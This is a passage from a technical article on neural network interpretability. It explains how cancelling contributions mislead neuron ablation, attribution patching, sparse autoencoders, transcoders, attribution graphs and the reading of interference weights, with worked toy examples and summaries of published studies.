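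The choice of replacement value can also reverse the result. Suppose each of the three features appears in half of all pictures, independently of the others, so that the average of $n_3$ is 1. Setting $n_3$ to its average has no effect on the dog picture, where it was already 1, but halves the response to a lone car, where it was 0. Setting $n_3$ to zero makes the neuron fire for dogs but doesn't change its response to a lone car. Both choices are valid, but zero removes the inhibition, while the average applies the same amount of it to every picture.

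If we know a feature's direction, we can remove that instead. A dog activates the three neurons by (1, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the car neuron's weights, so subtracting any multiple of (1, 0, 1) from the activations leaves the total unchanged. This is the correct result, because dogs have no net effect. Subtracting (1, 1, 0) from the activations for a picture of a car lowers the output from 1 to 0. This method requires finding the directions first, and if an error makes the estimated dog direction overlap with the car neuron's weights, dogs will appear to have an effect.

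### Are selective neurons more important?

If a neuron's label told us how much it matters, removing neurons that respond to only one thing should do more damage than removing neurons that respond to many. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They compared a unit's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

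$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

This measure is 1 if the unit is active for only one class, and 0 if its average activation is the same for every class. (In the convolutional networks, a unit was a feature map, which is one detector applied at every position in the image.) They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error increased.

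Removing selective units generally did no more damage than removing others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

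Cancellation could produce this result. Other units may offset a selective unit's contribution before it affects anything, and an unselective unit may be needed to offset the contributions of others. But Morcos and colleagues didn't measure contributions, and there are other explanations. Several units may carry the same information, or class selectivity may be the wrong measure. A good wheel detector would score low on it because many classes have wheels. The replacement value mattered here too. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, so the main experiments used zero.

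Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter a great deal for particular classes. They were also more specialised than random directions obtained by rotating the units, although the difference in importance for overall accuracy was small. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing a selective unit can impair some classes, not always the one the unit prefers, while gains in other classes leave overall accuracy unchanged. These gains and losses cancel in the accuracy score, whether or not anything cancels within the network.

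Brian Huang found a similar problem in *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, which tested ten neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to prepositions. Huang replaced each neuron's activations with those from random text, and then with those from text that matched on whether the word was a preposition. The results were inconsistent when measured by the model's loss on the next word, and for two neurons the random replacement improved the loss. They became much more consistent when Huang used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the whole distribution of predicted words moved. That measure is never negative, so a helpful change on one text can't cancel a harmful one on another. The result is suggestive at best, because it covers only ten neurons and one concept.

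Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, raise a more basic objection to ablating single units. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it, so it can show that this network depends on the neuron, but not that the task requires such a neuron. In the car example, $n_3$ is essential only because $n_1$ and $n_2$ respond to dogs and boats. A network trained without it might develop a clean car detector. To avoid this problem, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

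They also describe how to make a claim about, say, curve-detecting neurons easier to refute, by predicting that removing these neurons will hurt accuracy on images with curves in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead relies on curve directions spread over many neurons, removing one of those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons. This design is good for finding distributed features, but it needs an addition where contributions cancel, because removing a direction with no net effect does no damage, however large its gross effect is.

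### Gradients that add up to zero

Running a large model again for every neuron is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects of ablations from gradients. If a neuron has activation $a$, and $y$ is the output of interest, then replacing $a$ by $a'$ should change the output by approximately

$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron. The method is called attribution patching, and it assumes that the slope stays constant from $a$ to $a'$.

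That assumption fails even in the car example. If the car neuron has a bias of −0.1, its total on a picture of a dog is −0.1. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient is zero and all three upstream neurons get an attribution of zero. But removing $n_3$ would raise the output to 0.4. We can avoid this error by taking the gradient of the total before the ReLU and adding up positive and negative contributions separately, as Hamblin's team did for image classifiers.

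Cancellation between different paths through the network is harder to deal with. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ excites the output directly, and also activates a later neuron that inhibits the output:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1), \qquad y = a - m.$$

If $a = 2$, then $m = 1$ and $y = 1$. The gradient is +1 along the direct path and −1 through $m$, so the total is zero and the method predicts that removing the neuron will do nothing. But removing it lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, because $m$ reaches zero when $a$ falls to 1, and below that nothing cancels the direct path. The gradient therefore correctly predicts the effect of small changes but not of complete removal. Leavitt and Morcos describe the same failure in saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the important parts of an input. Some give no importance to a feature even though changing it alone would change the prediction.

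Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that attribution patching misses important components in two main ways. First, effects through direct and indirect paths can cancel. Second, in attention layers, the function that distributes attention can become almost flat, so a large change matters but a tiny one doesn't. Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses the second problem by recalculating the attention pattern instead of relying on its gradient.

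To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, the pass that blocks $m$'s layer leaves only the direct path, which has a slope of 1 and gives an estimated effect of size 2. The average is therefore above zero, and the neuron goes on the list of candidates to test with a real ablation. Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the probability that the list is missing important components.

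The absolute values remove the sign of the effect, and they can flag a neuron that makes no difference. If $m$ were $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, the two paths would cancel for every positive $a$, and removing the neuron would do nothing, yet it would still get a positive score. AtP\* scores are therefore useful for deciding which neurons to test, but they don't measure net effects.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also have little effect because of self-repair, in which later attention heads and MLP layers in a language model partly compensate for the missing component. Self-repair resembles cancellation because both can make a neuron with a large contribution seem unimportant, but in self-repair the compensation begins only after the ablation.

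Suppose neuron $m$ signals a car, a later backup neuron computes $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{car} - m)$, and the output is $m + k$. In the intact network, a car gives $m = 1$ and $k = 0$, so the output is 1. If we remove $m$, $k$ rises to 1 and the output stays the same. There was no cancellation at the output of the intact network, because the only contribution was +1 from $m$, which made the gross and net effects equal.

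We can separate the two by holding the later neurons at their original activations during the ablation. Here that keeps $k$ at 0, and the output drops from 1 to 0, which is what $m$ was contributing. When we removed $n_1$ and $n_3$ on the dog picture, there was no backup to hold fixed, and the output would stay at zero in any case. (The two effects can occur together. The backup neuron is silent in the intact network only because its own inputs, +1 from the car and −1 from $m$, cancel.)

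### Practical checks

- Test neurons in groups as well as singly, starting with all the upstream neurons that a feature activates. If the separate effects don't add up to the group's effect, look for a ReLU threshold or self-repair before putting the difference down to cancellation.
- Report a feature's gross and net effects, measured before the downstream neuron's nonlinearity. For dogs and the car neuron, these are 1 and 0. A net effect of 0 with a gross effect of 0 would mean something quite different, namely that no upstream neuron passes on any signal about dogs.
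- Use inputs where the overlapping features occur separately, and then combine them. The car neuron needs pictures of dogs without boats, boats without dogs, and each of them beside a car. For two features that nearly always appear together, such as dogs and leashes, this may mean making the pictures specially.

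## Do features found by sparse autoencoders and transcoders remove the problem?

For cars, dogs and boats, we simply wrote down how strongly each feature drives each neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates these numbers from a model's activations, without anyone listing the features in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. Let $x$ be the neurons' activations at one position in a text. The encoder turns them into a longer list of feature strengths (the sparse code), and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activations:

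$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + f_1d_1 + \dots + f_md_m .$$

Each $d_j$ is a column of the decoder and gives the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

The penalty matters because there are usually more features than neurons, so many different codes can rebuild the same activations. If trains are added to the earlier network, a train activates the three neurons by (1, 1, 1), but so does a mixture of half a car, half a dog and half a boat. When each feature's direction has length 1, the strengths add up to about 1.73 for the train and 2.12 for the mixture, so the penalty is lower for the train.

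It also favours the train when no train is present. A picture with a car, a dog and a boat gives (2, 2, 2), and the sparsest code for that is a single train of double strength. An SAE therefore depends on features being rare enough that they seldom combine like this. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer. More powerful algorithms exist for finding sparse codes, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model itself can't access.

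### Cancellation moves into the encoder

For the three-feature network, we can work out a perfect SAE by hand. Ignoring biases and scaling, it looks like this.

| Feature | Decoder column | Encoder row |
|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1) | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2) |
| boat | (0, 1, 1) | (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |

In Haufe's terms, the decoder column for "car" is the activation pattern and the encoder row is the filter. The encoder row is identical to the weights of the car neuron from earlier, so a dog's contributions to the car feature cancel in the same way. The SAE hasn't removed the cancellation, and anyone who reads its encoder weights one neuron at a time will make the same mistakes. In a trained SAE, the ReLU and biases can help keep the car feature inactive for a dog, so the encoder rows may need less subtraction than in this example.

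The advantage of these features is that each feature $j$ has a decoder vector $d_j$. If a downstream neuron has weights $w$, the dot product $w \cdot d_j$ is the net effect of feature $j$ on that neuron, up to the scaling of $d_j$. The analyst no longer has to interpret each upstream neuron's weight separately.

### How much clearer are the features?

Bricken and colleagues had one of the team score features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The sample covered 162 units and included both weak and strong activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

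One feature responded to Hebrew text. No neuron had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly, and the highest correlation between any neuron and the feature was only 0.1. Someone who labelled all 512 neurons would probably have concluded that the layer doesn't represent Hebrew.

Anthropic's language model Claude also predicted downstream effects better from descriptions of features than from descriptions of neurons. This is a fair test because the SAE's training never used information about those effects. Given a unit's description, Claude judged which output tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

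These results come from a tiny model, but later comparisons mostly agree. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random learned features in DINOv3, a vision model. For each unit, they generated four images that activate it, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and 28% of neurons and 74% of features scored above 2.5. This was a small pilot with one automated rater, and it measured only what activates a unit.

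In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when judged by their highest activations, but clearly harder when activations were sampled from their full range. Learned features were also much better at detecting particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they took the feature that best detected it and checked the example that activated that feature most strongly. The example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, but almost never did when they used the best neuron instead.

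### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network. To follow a feature into the next MLP layer, we still have to go through that layer's neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this step. It has an encoder and decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can stand in for the neurons.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further and lets each feature write to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as its own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

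$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

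Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to check whether these methods find them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gets around this with a small language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time. Most of the neurons were easy to interpret, so they could serve as known features for testing each method. The paper compares the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the closest vector that each method learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE.

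The transcoder did better, but 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45°, even though Korznikov and colleagues gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When large effects cancel, a small error in a feature's direction can cause a large error in its calculated net effect, so the larger the gross effect, the more precisely we need to know the direction. Suppose an SAE estimates the dog column as (1, 0, 0.9) instead of (1, 0, 1), a cosine similarity of 0.999. For the downstream neuron with weights (10.5, −9.5, −10.5), the true net effect of a dog is 0, but the calculated effect is 10.5 − 9.45 = 1.05, which is larger than the effect of a car, 1.

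Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a different doubt. In 13 openly available transcoders, they found many features that closely match a single neuron in both their encoder and decoder vectors. In the later layers of Google's Gemma models, these made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of the activations.

The features that are not neuron-like might reveal distributed representations, but the evidence for them is weaker. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian (the matrix of how much each output changes with a small change in each input) with that of the original layer. The similarity was about 0.3 with all the features, about the same with only the neuron-like ones, and about 0.05 with only the others. When they trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starts, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other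 run, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. Increasing the number of features to a million raised the number of matches only to 22,000.

Earlier evidence on reproducibility was more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues found that features from two separately trained models had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts. But that test compared when features are active, which is less demanding than comparing their encoder and decoder vectors. The remaining features also seem useful in some cases. When Gemma had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons became active and none was dedicated to red. Transcoder features each combined two to four neurons, and some responded only to red.

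### Tracing features on a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, add a correction for its errors, and hold attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. The connections between features are then linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a weight of $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the edge between them is

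$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t} .$$

This is a contribution in the same sense as before, but with features instead of neurons. The edges into a feature add up to its total before the threshold is applied.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for producing their first letters, and these activate features for producing "DAG".

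Reading the weights $w_{s \to t}$ directly would in principle describe the model on every prompt. But with millions of features, many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together, and these interference weights don't affect the model's behaviour. On a single prompt, only about a hundred features are active at each position and the rest contribute nothing, so most of the interference disappears. However, the resulting graph explains only that prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method, including for openly available models.

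Contributions can still cancel within a graph. To decide which features to display, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges (or set negative ones to zero) and rescale them so that the edges into each feature add up to 1. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, taking absolute values gives the sources influence scores of 5/9 and 4/9, although the net input is only 1. The scores are therefore closer to gross than to net effects. They make sense for choosing what to examine, since a strongly inhibiting feature may be important, but they don't measure what would happen if both sources were removed.

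To check the influence scores, the researchers changed features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. The graphs were less reliable across more layers. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded similarly (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

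The graphs also leave out features that have been inhibited. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for well-known people. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the "can't answer" features because they are inactive, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

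The sparsity penalty gives cross-layer transcoders a further weakness. The penalty on a feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, so one early feature incurs a smaller penalty than four features in successive layers. Training can therefore favour a shortcut even where the original model works in several steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph was much shorter and didn't show this interaction. If the original model does work this way, the simpler graph misrepresents how it reaches the answer.

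### Missing and divided features

No dictionary of features rebuilds a model's activations perfectly. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit. With 131,072 features, this rose to 94.5%. For the cross-layer transcoders, the reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model with 10 million features and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

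Attribution graphs use error nodes to represent the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. These nodes affect other features but are themselves unexplained. In one example, a model refuses a request for malware whose spelling is garbled. Almost all of the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. Error nodes are a particular problem where contributions cancel, because a feature may seem to have a large effect when an error node offsets most of it.

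Adding more features reduces the error but causes **feature splitting**, in which one feature is replaced by several more specific ones. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one that responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. These distinctions are real but may not be the ones an analyst wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To calculate the net effect of "about to say during", we would have to find all the features that represent it and add up their effects.

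Chanin and colleagues (2024) described **feature absorption**, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the cases the general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Its label would probably be "US cities", and an analyst who ablated it on a sentence about New York would find no effect. The analyst could mistake this for cancellation, or for evidence that New York being a US city doesn't affect the model's output, when another feature carries that information.

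### Features that look alike

Even a feature with an accurate label can have an unexpected effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that each respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. Both were active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

The features' connections explained why their effects differed. The feature that had no effect when inhibited was mainly connected to features for colour codes in programming. As expected, when the question was about the hex code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

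Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would score 0.5. When Claude saw only each feature's strongest examples, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding each feature's main downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words the feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic chose these groups because they were confusing, but they suggest that labelling features by their strongest examples has much the same weakness as labelling neurons that way.

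### Features built from groups of neurons

Even if we knew every feature in a layer, we would still not have a simple account of any one neuron, because its activation would be a long sum over features that may be unrelated. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate their sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This matters for explaining why a particular neuron fires or predicting what else will change if it is removed, but it may not matter for understanding what the layer does, because the rest of the network receives only the layer's combined output.

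Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, keep the connection to neurons by building each feature from a small group that tends to be active together. They record a layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

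Each column of $Z$ is a feature, with an entry for every neuron, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature on each token. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero. The car example already has this form, since $n = Df$ and the amount of dog in a picture can't be negative. The method solves for the strengths directly, so there is no encoder to interpret, but separating a car from a dog still requires the same subtraction.

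Shafran and colleagues tested their features by amplifying them while a model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the text expressed the intended concept and remained fluent. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, their features did better than SAE features in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts average activations on neutral text from those on text about the concept. Their features were about as good as publicly available SAEs at detecting concepts. However, the researchers compared 100 of their features with 100 random ones from much larger SAEs. A small set of features probably covers broader concepts, which may be easier to steer towards.

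Their analysis of weekdays is also a rare example of opposing effects in a language model. In GPT-2 Large, the features for all seven days share one group of neurons, and each day also has its own neurons. The table shows how amplifying two of these groups changed the model's scores for three of the days. The sums were added for this report.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
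| shared by all days | +5.8 | +5.7 | +6.0 |
| only in Tuesday's feature | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 |
| sum | +2.5 | +6.2 | +3.6 |

The neurons specific to Tuesday hardly promote Tuesday. They mostly suppress the other days, which the shared neurons promote. If the two effects add up, more than half of the shared neurons' promotion of Monday cancels, and Tuesday comes out ahead. This sum is an extrapolation, because Shafran and colleagues amplified the two groups separately. They have also tried the method only with fewer than 500 features per layer.

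## Can the weights between learned features be read directly?

Attribution graphs avoid most interference weights, but each graph describes the model on only one prompt. To describe the model on every prompt, we would have to read the weights between features directly and work out which of them are interference.

### Why connections overlap

Suppose a network has to pass cars, dogs and boats from one layer to a later one, so that each feature activates its own copy and nothing else. Ideally, the virtual weights would be 1 from each feature to its copy and 0 everywhere else. If the residual stream has only two dimensions, the network can write the features in directions 120° apart and read each one along the same direction. The virtual weights are then

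$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No choice of directions gives the ideal weights, because the ideal matrix has rank 3 and a matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. So the dog feature has a useless weight of −1/2 to the later car feature. As before, the ReLU hides this weight's effect unless a car is also present.

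This is the cancellation problem in a new place. A virtual weight is a dot product with one term for each dimension of the stream. For two unrelated features these terms should cancel, but with more features than dimensions they can't cancel completely for every pair, and what remains is an interference weight. (The train's leftover effect of 1/2 on the car neuron, in the example with four features, was the same kind of thing.)

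In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah named this weight superposition and worked out the algebra. Let $u_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in the earlier layer, $v_j$ the direction of feature $j$ in the later one, and $W^*_{ij}$ the ideal weight between them. The compressed weight matrix is roughly

$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

so the virtual weight from feature $k$ to feature $l$ is

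$$v_l^\top W u_k \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot u_k)(v_j \cdot v_l).$$

If all the directions have length 1, the term with $i = k$ and $j = l$ is the ideal weight, and the other terms leak in from other connections. A connection leaks only if its source overlaps with $k$ and its target overlaps with $l$. When both overlaps are 0.2, 4% of its strength leaks. But if 2,500 connections of strength 1 leak this much with random signs, the total typically has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{2500} \times 0.04 = 2$, which is larger than any of the ideal weights.

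### A toy model with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the effect where they knew which connections a network needed. They reused the compression model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 100 features that are each present 2% of the time and a stream of 20 dimensions. The network computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad U = W^\top W .$$

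The earlier work used this model to study how features are arranged. Olah and colleagues treated it as a circuit for copying each feature to itself. Copying requires only the 100 virtual weights on the diagonal of $U$, which contains 10,000. All 10,000 come from the 2,000 numbers in $W$, so they can't vary independently.

They considered two main definitions of an interference weight. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight that training the full matrix directly would produce, and counts the difference as interference. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in the loss. A weight is real if removing it makes the loss noticeably worse, and interference otherwise.

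The definitions can give different results. If compression shrinks a weight from 1 to 0.8, the first definition splits it into a real part of 1 and interference of −0.2, while the second counts the whole weight as real. The first definition also counts useful connections that the compressed network never learned, because they would appear in the full matrix. The second is more practical for finding which of a network's existing weights do something useful.

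Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and compared its weights with the first network's. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still disagreed. Retraining could therefore help identify interference. In a language model, though, we would first have to match the features of the two networks, and many transcoder features have no close match.

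In this model, size is also a fairly good guide, because the real weights are mostly larger. That isn't true of language models. Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature, for example, had real and apparently spurious weights of similar size. To imitate this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a random matrix that connects features only within eight separate blocks, and they squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The result took some careful tuning, and they found no version that kept all the properties they wanted when they trained it to convergence. It shows that overlap can happen, but says little about how common it is.

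Another of their experiments helps explain why interference weights can be large. It used two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never appeared together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. A negative weight between two features that never appear together doesn't increase the loss on the training data, so training does little to keep it small. Some of the largest weights may therefore connect features that never appear together.

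The leakage formula is also limited because it assumes that compressed connections add up. Suppose a network stores two rare features in one dimension as $f_1 - f_2$ and has to double each one. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the formula gives a weight of $2(1)(1) + 2(-1)(-1) = 4$. But a weight of 2 is enough, because the features can share it. Olah and colleagues suspect that compressed weights are sometimes closer to a maximum than to a sum. If so, standard methods for recovering a sparse signal from a compressed one may not work on these weights, since they assume linear compression.

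### A small transformer as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a transformer they trained on real English text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer, then multiplied out the matrices to get every virtual weight between its input tokens, text positions, transcoder features and output tokens.

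The weights fall into six families. An input is either one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions, and each of the four attention heads has its own weights.

| From | To | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| inputs, directly | outputs | 21 |
| inputs, directly | features | 21 |
| features | outputs | 17 |
| inputs, through attention | outputs | 84 |
| inputs, through attention | features | 84 |
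| pairs of inputs | attention scores | 105 |

There are about 331 million weights in total, over 100 times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model exactly. The small size also helps because we already know what each input and output token is, so if a weight between two tokens makes no sense, the cause can't be a badly learned feature.

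Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. **Effectiveness** measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If the weight $w$ connects a source with activation $s$ to output token $j$, and the model gives that token probability $p_j$, its effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, E\!\left[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $E$ is an average over text. The result is in nats, the natural-logarithm units of a language model's loss. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is tiny when the output token is very unlikely. With the source active at strength 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 10% scores 0.045, which is 10,000 times as much.

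**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful, in the narrow sense that it makes the model worse at predicting text. For a weight to an output token, the change at one position in a text is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

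When $s = 1$, $w = 1$ and $p_j = 0.5$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats if $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.38 nats if $j$ is wrong. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating a weight's average effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used about a billion tokens for a random sample of weights.

### From "IN" to "utions"

One of their examples is the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three main paths to the output scores "E" highest. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token to which all three paths give a fairly high score.

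The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight doesn't reflect even a rare technical term. In the formula for helpfulness, the second term is always zero because "utions" is never the correct token, and the first is always negative because the weight is positive. Removing the weight therefore always lowers the loss, but only slightly, because other paths push "utions" down strongly enough to keep its probability low. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

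Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness. "T" came first, "E" came second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. This is good evidence that the narrow stream produces interference, because there would be no reason for the "utions" weight to be large if training could set it separately.

Large weights aren't always misleading, though. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to an East Asian full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Another feature responded mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights were to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones. An analyst who saw only the raw weights couldn't have known which feature's largest weights were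 misleading.

### A newline feature with cancelling inputs

Cancellation is clearest in a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, especially in repeated declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to a token's position. The weight from the newline token is positive but small. Some other whitespace tokens weakly activate the feature, even though its strongest negative weights come from them.

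Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Across 271 stretches of text, Turner and colleagues found that when the direct position input rose by 1, the input through attention fell by 0.993 on average ($r^2 = 0.912$). Their sum was roughly constant and at most about 30% of the input required to activate the feature. Reading only the direct weights would therefore suggest that the feature responds more strongly at certain positions, the opposite of those suggested by the attention path alone.

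The feature depends on attention to surrounding code, such as "public" or a closing bracket and semicolon. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input. The negative direct weights raise the threshold for the other whitespace tokens, so the feature fires mostly on newlines. Ranking the weights by effectiveness put these negative weights at the top of the list, although the newline's own weight had looked unimportant.

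This is more direct evidence of cancellation than the weekday neurons in GPT-2 Large, because Turner and colleagues measured both inputs on the same text. But it covers only one feature, and the network was trained without weight decay. Weight decay might have shrunk the two inputs.

### How many weights can be removed?

If most virtual weights were interference, we could delete them and read what was left. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, least effective first, and measured the loss on new text.

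| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

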